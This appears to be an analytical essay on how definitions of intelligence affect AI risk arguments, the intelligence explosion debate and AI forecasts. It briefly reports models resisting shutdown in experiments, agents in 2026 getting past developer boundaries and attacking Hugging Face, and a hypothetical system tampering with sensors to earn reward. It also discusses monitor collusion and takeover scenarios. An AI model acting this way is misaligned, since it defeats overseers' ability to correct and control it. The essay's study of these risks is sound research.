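
Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any kind of reasoning that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no other kind of intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goals and would act on whatever goals it had, though he leaves open how often it would reflect. His case depends on the claim that the agent would rarely revise its final goals.

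A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, because it has no other standard. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. Häggström allows exceptions for bargains. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopted the new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then agree, because agreeing would lead to more paperclips.

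Häggström responds to the idea that the Go program can't have certain thoughts by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can. But intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them would lead to fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and the program will reject it. If it means that killing them would reduce the balance of pleasure over pain, the program can accept the claim and carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

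Häggström admits that his reply fails if what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" is true. This requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but can't rule out the combination, so he treats it as lowering the risk without removing it. For example, if someone gives the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it is false and zero if it is true, the overall risk is 7%. The risk may be above zero even if the Tall Order is true, because if pleasure is all that matters morally, a superintelligence might replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

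Häggström's reply refutes the charge that the argument must be invalid by describing a consistent agent that thinks broadly and keeps a terrible goal. The reply is weaker as a prediction about real machines, and he concedes some circularity in assuming that stable final goals are possible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that perfectly maximising anything takes more computation than a physical system can do, so every real agent only approximates it. An agent with several loosely organised aims, like a person, might change them more easily than a paperclip maximiser.

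### Where reflection leads

An agent that can revise its goals won't necessarily revise them towards human ethics. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point is for both to enjoy the game. Another adult might also consider more than the game itself, but decide that the child needs to learn how to lose, and play to win.

Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI. Müller, who posted as VCM, said that he and Cannon could be read as assuming that the results of reflection "are not random". That assumption is not enough to make people safe, because machines could all predictably settle on values that give no weight to people. Müller also said that orthogonality, as he and Cannon understood it, means that an agent can't consider certain moral claims. Readers objected that it means only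 that considering a claim need not change what the agent wants, not that the agent can't consider it.

The readers seem to be right about this. As a modest illustration, Anthropic's Mythos 5 noted that its target might be real, but this made little difference to what it did.

Müller conceded that premise 1 might need to say only that superintelligent AI *could* escape control. He also offered a more formal version of the argument. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, there is an existential risk. There is such a prospect, so there is an existential risk. This version is valid because both premises describe the same system. The disagreement is then over whether one system could have both properties, and Häggström's paperclip maximiser suggests that it could. Müller still had a fair point that people who picture AI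 as instrumental intelligence should explain how that picture applies to the machines developers are building, not just to the agents of decision theory.

Häggström describes a range of possibilities between orthogonality and the Tall Order. If agents kept revising their goals until they reached stable ones, orthogonality would mean that nearly any goal could be stable, and the Tall Order would mean that only one could. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, some good for people and some not. Developers would then need to start a system close enough to one of the good goals for it to settle there.

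*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps orthogonality by leaving reflection out of the definition of intelligence. It uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for questioning whether the goal deserves pursuing. This removes the ambiguity, but we still need to know whether very capable machines will also be wise. The paper acknowledges that wisdom is harder to measure because, unlike intelligence, it has no benchmarks and can only be judged from individual cases.

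### Whether an intelligent machine would know what we mean

The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Stuart Russell had a similar disagreement on the Munk Debates podcast, where Russell argued that the quest for true AI is an existential risk and Mitchell argued that it isn't. Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even people have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good" as a single objective.

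Mitchell's use of the word is closer to everyday English. But her definition is reassuring only if developers build nothing powerful that falls short of it. A machine that could seize power stations without understanding its instructions would be dangerous even though it would not count as truly intelligent. Understanding an instruction also differs from wanting to follow it. A con artist, for example, must understand very well what the victim wants, but uses that understanding to deceive them.

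Mitchell's point is stronger against one scenario, in which a machine causes disaster by taking a careless instruction literally. If machines get better at understanding people as their other skills improve, such accidents should become rarer. But GPT-6.2 Astra's users found that these abilities don't always improve together.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. This is enough to answer someone who thinks a superintelligence is certain to be kind, but a claim about what is possible doesn't show that a harmful superintelligence is likely.

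Tarsney carefully states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that making a system very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals. Some people read a much stronger claim into the word "orthogonality", that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so a superintelligence's goals will be like a random draw from every possible goal. On that reading, disaster would be almost certain, because hardly any of those goals would leave room for people. But developers train models on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, so they don't draw goals at random.

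The argument for danger needs a claim between these two, that there is a substantial chance the systems developers actually build will have goals that seriously conflict with ours. The evidence for this has to come from how training works. Grace is fairly hopeful, because face-generating programs learn from examples and almost never leave out the nose, so a system that learns human values from examples may also get them nearly right. Small errors may not matter much, since people's values already differ.

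Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that small errors across all situations would do little harm, but they worry about values that are right in ordinary cases and completely wrong in a few. Suppose people reward a system whenever its sensors show a building is safe. The system can earn the reward by keeping the building safe or by tampering with the sensors, and people who see only the readings can't tell which it did. More examples of the same kind would not fix this, because the reward itself is wrong. Grace's comparison with faces also works less well for tasks no one has done before, because there are no good examples to copy.

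### From capability to power

Müller and Cannon's first premise includes the separate claim that more intelligence brings more power. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this claim when they divide intelligence into capability and power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the stages between a capable model and its effects on society: a company turns the model into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although failing to modernise is very costly.

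They also think human ability comes mainly from mastering tools, which now include AI. On this view, we should compare AI with people who have AI, rather than people without it. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of an interview with Kapoor, even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world.

The chain describes AI that has effects only after people adopt it, so it doesn't cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which didn't need any institution to adapt first. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the second claim, since agents repeatedly got past boundaries that their developers had meant to hold. People regained control each time, so the incidents don't show that control would fail permanently. Narayanan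 and Kapoor also limit their claim to a period in which AI is already far more advanced than today's, and say they don't know what will follow it. Human choices may also give little protection if companies make them one at a time under competitive pressure, as in gradual disempowerment.

### Elephants, gnats and corporations

Grace questions whether intelligence explains human power. She thinks people dominate other animals largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. An AI somewhat cleverer than one person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

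Other advantages can matter more than intelligence. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. By Grace's rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust also bring power, and AI systems may lack all of these. Some tasks leave little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, or long-range weather forecasting, where chaos limits accuracy. Taking over the world would also require so much effort that it is a poor way to achieve most goals, such as finding romance, which is Grace's example.

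She then rewrites the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, but most people don't expect them to end the world. If the argument applies equally well to corporations, it must be missing a step.

Jenner and Treutlein answer most of this by changing the claim. Their argument requires only that developers keep building more capable systems until some can take over, even if the first AI slightly better than a person can't. Competition encourages this. For example, if one party uses AI to win an election, its opponent needs a better AI to win the next one. The argument also needs room for improvement only in some important tasks, so it doesn't matter that there is none in noughts and crosses. They consider corporations less worrying because each consists of a fairly small number of people,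 who don't fully share its goals and find it hard to coordinate.

Grace's explanation of human success is also less reassuring than it first seems. AI models start with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, and she guesses they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her objection is strongest when applied to a single system slightly above human level with few rights or resources. But she says the total amount of AI thinking matters, and companies now run thousands of agents.

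But the capability needed for a takeover also rises as people's defences improve. A soldier with a modern rifle has far more firepower than one with a sword but still can't conquer a city alone, because its defenders have modern weapons too. People could likewise use some AI systems to guard against others, though this would work only if the guard systems didn't cooperate with the ones they were monitoring. The Hugging Face attack makes such cooperation easier to imagine, but the agents in that attack shared an obstacle, and none of them had the job of stopping the others.

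### A danger without a definition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the search for a definition is irrelevant. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. They add that developers could build intelligence without being able to define it, just as people made fire long before they understood combustion. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever explains why, over thirty years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry while chimpanzees won none, and for whatever explains similar differences. They apply the label to the ability to predict and steer the world.

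They are right that a machine's effects don't depend on what we call it. But nobody has yet seen a superintelligence the way people in a forest fire can see the flames. To judge whether one is coming, we need to decide what to measure, and a test score, a prediction loss and a count of permissions can lead to different conclusions. The Nobel Prizes don't answer Grace's objection. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did chemistry, so the prizes reflect accumulated knowledge as well as brains. Defining intelligence as the ability to steer the world builds influence into the definition, a drawback it shares with optimisation power.

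### The argument in terms of abilities and goals

We can avoid the problem by stating the argument without the disputed word:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are better than the best human teams at long-term planning, research, deception and breaking into computers.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that conflict with what people want, and will persist when people object.
3. These systems will have, or be able to get, enough access and resources to act on those goals.
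4. People, even with help from other AI systems, will fail to stop them in time and will be unable to recover.

Evidence for the claim about abilities comes from testing each ability, as Epoch did when it had a model attack Firefox. A high overall score is a reason to run such tests but can't replace them.

The claim about goals needs evidence of how models behave across many situations, including ones that don't appear to be monitored. Theory hasn't settled the claim yet. Tarsney concludes that there is still no satisfactory general proof that agents with most goals would tend to seek power, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish the strong version the argument needs.

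Müller and Cannon's objection still raises the empirical question of whether more capable systems tend to have better goals. The results so far are mixed. In Schlatter's shutdown experiments, the three most capable models were the ones that resisted. In Anthropic's recreation of its security incident, two newer models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, but their training may explain this better than their capability does.

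To assess the claim about access, researchers have to record which accounts, machines and permissions agents already have, and test in an isolated environment whether agents can get more. The claim that people will fail to stop them is the hardest to support, because nobody can run an experiment on permanent loss of control. Researchers can instead compare how quickly attackers and defenders improve, and measure how long people take to notice and contain real incidents.

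### Premises and definitions compared

The table applies each definition to the four-step argument. "Holds" means the definition gives no new reason to doubt the step, "weakens" means the step needs further evidence, and "fails" means the step is false or has no clear meaning. The entry on goals for ecological intelligence draws on *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which argues that evolved intelligence comes with values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Developers, however, choose what an AI is rewarded for in training, and they can choose badly.

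| Meaning of "intelligence" | AI can far exceed people | It would gain decisive influence | Its goals could be almost anything | People could lose control for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests | Holds for most tested skills | Weakens: scores leave out access | Holds: scores don't measure goals | Weakens: general tests omit deception |
| Predicting text | Holds | Weakens: prediction alone changes nothing | Holds: one base model can serve opposite goals | Weakens: loss doesn't measure evasion |
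| Reaching goals in one domain | Holds: chess programs already do | Fails: the program can't leave its board | Holds | Fails, unless people misuse it |
| Reaching goals in many domains | Holds | Weakens: depends on access and opposition | Holds as a possibility; training affects how likely it is | Holds if goals conflict and defences fail |
| Judging goals as well as reaching them | Weakens: a higher standard | Weakens: depends on access and opposition | Weakens; fails if reflection leads to human ethics | Weakens, but less reflective systems could still escape |
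| Ability to steer the world | Weakens: AI must have influence to qualify | Holds by definition | Holds | Holds if goals conflict and defences fail |
| Fit with an environment | Fails as an overall ranking; holds for particular environments | Holds in computer networks; weakens elsewhere | Weakens for evolved minds; depends on training for AI | Weakens in unfamiliar environments |
| Capacity of a group | Holds without any single superhuman mind | Holds if members cooperate and have access | Holds: groups can produce results no member wants | Holds, even if no system seizes power |

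## Does a broader definition weaken the case for an intelligence explosion?

Many people who expect AI to far surpass human ability think it will do so through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. Broader definitions of intelligence seem to weaken the case for this. If human ability comes mostly from tools, institutions and other people, a brilliant machine working alone might be no better at inventing its successor than a brilliant person on a desert island.

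### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the argument in 1965. In outline, it runs:

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
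4. Those machines could design still better ones, so there would be an intelligence explosion and people would fall far behind.

Good compared his machine with single people, but no single person could design a modern AI model. A machine might outperform each of a company's engineers at their own job and still get less done than all of them together. This gap in his argument is fairly easy to close, because the company could run many copies of the machine. A more serious gap is that Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the one before.

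In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that there will be AI as intelligent as people, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any person, and soon after that superintelligence, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The step to superintelligence relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

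Suppose each generation of AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the latest system is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no system is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns of this kind would defeat the argument.

Chalmers pointed out that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, even though it is unclear what "10% more intelligent" means without one. The argument works for any capacity that helps AI build AI with more of that capacity, provided that other important abilities increase along with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate, so even someone who thinks intelligence is many different abilities can accept the argument in this form.

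### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet argued against the idea in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, two years before he published his own definition of intelligence. He relied on the no-free-lunch theorem and four claims about people and science. Yudkowsky replied the following month.

Chollet first claimed that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works as part of a body and a way of life, and he thought a human brain in an octopus's body would probably fare badly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution shaped our brains for life on the savannah, yet people with those brains have walked on the Moon. Some brains evidently cope with a much wider range of situations than others, and a machine might cope with a wider range still.

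Chollet also argued that circumstances, rather than brains, limit what people achieve. If brains were the limit, people with an IQ of 170 would solve problems that nobody else could solve, but most of them lead ordinary lives. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little from differences among people about what a very different brain could do. He thought the enormous difference between people and chimpanzees was a better guide. This is a good reply about superintelligence, but a weaker one about how an explosion would begin. Early gains would be small, and Chollet's evidence suggests that small gains in one mind's ability often achieve little by themselves.

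The essay's main argument for a collective view of intelligence was that most of our ability lies outside our heads, in books, machines, mathematics and institutions. Because no human brain has ever designed something more intelligent than itself, Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole would have to do it. Yudkowsky objected that how much a mind gets from civilisation depends on the mind, since a chimpanzee surrounded by libraries learns nothing from them. That autumn he had also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it overtook the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

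AlphaGo Zero learned a game with exact rules, so it could play millions of practice matches quickly. AI research can't be simulated this way, and testing an idea can take weeks on thousands of chips. But Chollet's claim is somewhat weaker than it was in 2017, because language models are now trained on much of what civilisation has written down.

Finally, Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thought science had progressed at a roughly constant pace while the number of scientists and their funding grew exponentially. He reasoned that the easy discoveries come first and that researchers spend more and more time learning what others have done. Yudkowsky replied that no discovery has yet given scientists better brains, whereas an AI would use its discoveries to improve its own intelligence.

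Even if Chollet was right that progress has kept a constant pace, it could still accelerate. When steady progress takes exponentially growing effort, doubling the growth rate of effort should double the pace of progress. Human effort can't grow much faster than people can train and hire scientists, but AI models can be copied without this limit.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement will take more work than the last, and an intelligence explosion could stall.

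Another objection is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. An AI that writes programs instantly will still have to wait for experiments, chips and electricity.

Thorstad also doubts that improvements in the ingredients of intelligence produce equal improvements in intelligence. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting. The same is true of AI models' scores on Ho and colleagues' capability index.

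A defender of the intelligence explosion argument can answer that a test score is the wrong measure. The feedback depends on how much research a system does, and ten extra points on an index might double that amount or multiply it by ten. This answer is fair, but the defender then has to measure research output directly.

### How much a bottleneck matters

Suppose AI makes 26% of research work instant and the other 74% takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 74, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. If AI makes 90% of the work instant, the project takes ten days and research goes ten times as fast. The table also includes a more realistic case, in which AI speeds up its share of the work tenfold instead of making it instant.

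| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share becomes instant | Overall speed if that share becomes 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

Automating the first quarter of the work speeds up research only a little, while going from 90% to 99% makes it up to a further ten times faster. A company that is steadily automating its research may therefore seem to be barely accelerating for a long time. The calculation also assumes that researchers keep the same mix of tasks. They would probably do more of whatever had become easier, for example by running many small experiments instead of one large one, which would reduce the effect of the bottleneck.

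### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Thorstad's point about harder ideas doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen, because better AI also does more research. A simple growth model shows which effect wins. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research under way. In suitable units,

growth rate of A = R / A^(1/r)

Dividing by A^(1/r) represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The number r is the return to research: each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, A doubles r times. As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does the research, R grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

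growth rate of A = A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is greater than 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster; when it is less than 1, progress continues but slows down. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year.

| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
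| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

With r at 2, the model goes to infinity after 41 months. This is physically impossible, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to apply before then.

In Bloom's figures on chips, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of the result. That makes r about 5 in this model, far above the threshold, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough to rule out an intelligence explosion. This doesn't show that AI would cause one, because chips differ from AI software and twice as many transistors don't do twice as much research. For software, Ege Erdil and two colleagues estimated in 2024 that returns were below 1 for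 the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, with a lot of uncertainty about both.

Bottlenecks raise the threshold that r must exceed. Suppose research depends equally on the researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the work while computing power stays fixed, r has to exceed 2 before progress speeds up. If some essential step can't go faster at all, no value of r will produce an explosion. A higher r will only bring research up to that step's pace sooner.

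### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence on whether the feedback has begun. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

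The table gives the main figures, from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
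| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help and is progressing at twice the old pace with it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, mentions two Anthropic researchers with different views. One now tries far more ideas because each no longer takes a day or two to program, and the other thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

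The pace of AI progress can double without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. At that time Claude wrote only a tiny share of Anthropic's code, so AI systems doing research can't have been the cause. Evidently, a new training method can raise the pace once without making it keep rising. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss could have a similar explanation.

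An explosion requires the pace to keep rising as AI improves, and one doubling can't establish that. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But the growth model also predicts a lasting change, to a higher constant speed, when r is at or near the threshold. A slow period before late 2025 may also have made the increase look larger than it was.

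Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as saying that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but he adds that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. Outsiders would need that analysis to estimate r. METR's conclusion deserves some weight, since its staff saw the evidence and had no duty to agree with the company, but for now other researchers have to take it largely on trust.

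### Ten times the work for twice the progress

The assessment also gives some support to people who emphasise bottlenecks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and training runs are growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

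Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, a two- to threefold improvement requires the work to go four to nine times faster, which is the square of the improvement. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that the work would have to go about ten times faster.

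Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up needed at about five times and disputes an Anthropic claim that implied about forty. The disagreement is mostly about how strong the bottlenecks are. All these estimates imply that most of the extra work does not turn into extra progress.

Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's guess. METR regards the polls as very loose evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are much better, but people may still be poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

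### What "led 26%" counts

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is carried out by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure measures the share of work Claude led, not the share of time saved, so it can't be put into the bottleneck calculation to conclude that research goes 1.35 times as fast.

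IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how employees carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least collaborating in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

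Claude may save little time on a task it leads. If an engineer used to spend an hour setting up a training run that lasts a week, the run still takes a week after Claude takes over the set-up. Claude may also save a lot of time on a task it doesn't lead, for instance by helping a researcher finish a three-day analysis in an afternoon. The real speed-up could therefore be well above or below 1.35. The rise from under 1% is also less dramatic than it looks, since a small improvement can move a task from "collaborating" to "leading". The grader was also a Claude model, and nobody knows whether that raised or lowered the figure.

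If METR is right that progress has doubled, and AI accounts for most of the change, then AI must be saving a good deal of time on work it doesn't lead.

### Choosing what to work on

The tasks left to people may be the most important ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trial in which agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not work as cleanly on full-scale models.

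Anthropic also tested whether models could choose the next step in a research session. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. The improvement between models is more informative, and it suggests that judgement may also become less of a bottleneck.

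Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that new ideas such as the transformer (the design behind current language models) arrive years apart. If so, a lack of brilliant ideas would slow AI research less than Chollet's account of science suggests.

### Where the delays move

Evidence from scientists in other fields shows more clearly what happens when only part of research gets faster. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is like working about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

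But the extra research often has to wait. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a longer list of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and it asked for impressions rather than measuring output. Even so, the pattern matches what the bottleneck calculation predicts.

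How far the survey applies to AI research depends on what the later stages of research involve. A biologist with an idea about a protein must make the protein and test it in living cells, whereas an AI researcher can run an experiment on a computer and often have a program score the result. This makes AI research unusually easy to speed up, so the survey is a better guide to how slowly an intelligence explosion would spread to medicine than to whether one could start.

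AI research has bottlenecks of its own. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become one at Anthropic. The company now has Claude check every proposed change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service. Automating the check removes the delay, but copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. A shortage of computing power is harder to overcome, because agents can make better use of the chips a company has but can't quickly build a chip factory.

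### A loop made of people and machines

Chollet ends his essay by saying that intelligence already improves itself recursively, at the level of civilisation and at a roughly linear pace. In his view, this feedback loop is too large and has too many delays to produce an intelligence explosion.

A company like Anthropic is a much smaller feedback loop than civilisation as a whole. Its researchers and agents can build a better model and use it to work on its successor before the public has heard of it, without waiting for the rest of civilisation to adopt the model, rewrite laws or retrain workers. If research is collective, the feedback therefore occurs in a laboratory of people, agents and computers rather than in a single machine. Good's argument still applies to the laboratory if the returns to research are high enough, but neither Chollet's definition of intelligence nor Good's determines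 whether they are.

The collective view makes one version of the explosion less likely, in which a lone program rewrites itself over a weekend with no new experiments or hardware. A laboratory's research depends on chips, electricity and money from outside, and for now on people who choose the problems and check the results. Each of these dependencies can slow self-improvement, and some give people a chance to stop it. Anthropic and its competitors are working to automate the human part, so the longest-lasting delays will probably be physical.

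## How the definition moves forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events. One may give the year when AI can do any office job, and another the year when robots can also wire a house. They could agree on how AI will progress and still give dates decades apart.

When two forecasts use different definitions, the order of their dates can help show whether the forecasters also disagree about facts. Suppose one person expects AI to beat the best surgeons in 2030, and another doesn't expect it to beat an average surgeon until 2050. Their different definitions can't explain the gap, because AI can't beat the best surgeons before it can beat an average one. If the dates were the other way round, both people could be right.

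### Every task and every occupation

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outdo people at everything (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They worded the question differently for two groups. One group estimated when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Their combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The other group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

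The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. A similar gap appeared in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 put the automation of all tasks about 45 years away and the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

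Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Working through examples may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". Or those asked about occupations may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

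Even when the definition stayed the same, the wording of the question changed the forecasts. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Others, asked for the probability by particular years, gave answers that implied this point was 34 years away.

Changing the event being forecast can also move the date a long way. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median respondent expected an even chance of AI being able to automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore added 25 years to the median forecast.

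A clear definition lets us see when a forecast was wrong, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. The researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years after the survey.

### What current forecasts are about

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when two kinds of AI will arrive. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar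 work, which isn't quite the same, because an AI could replace every accountant in a firm without being better than the best accountant.

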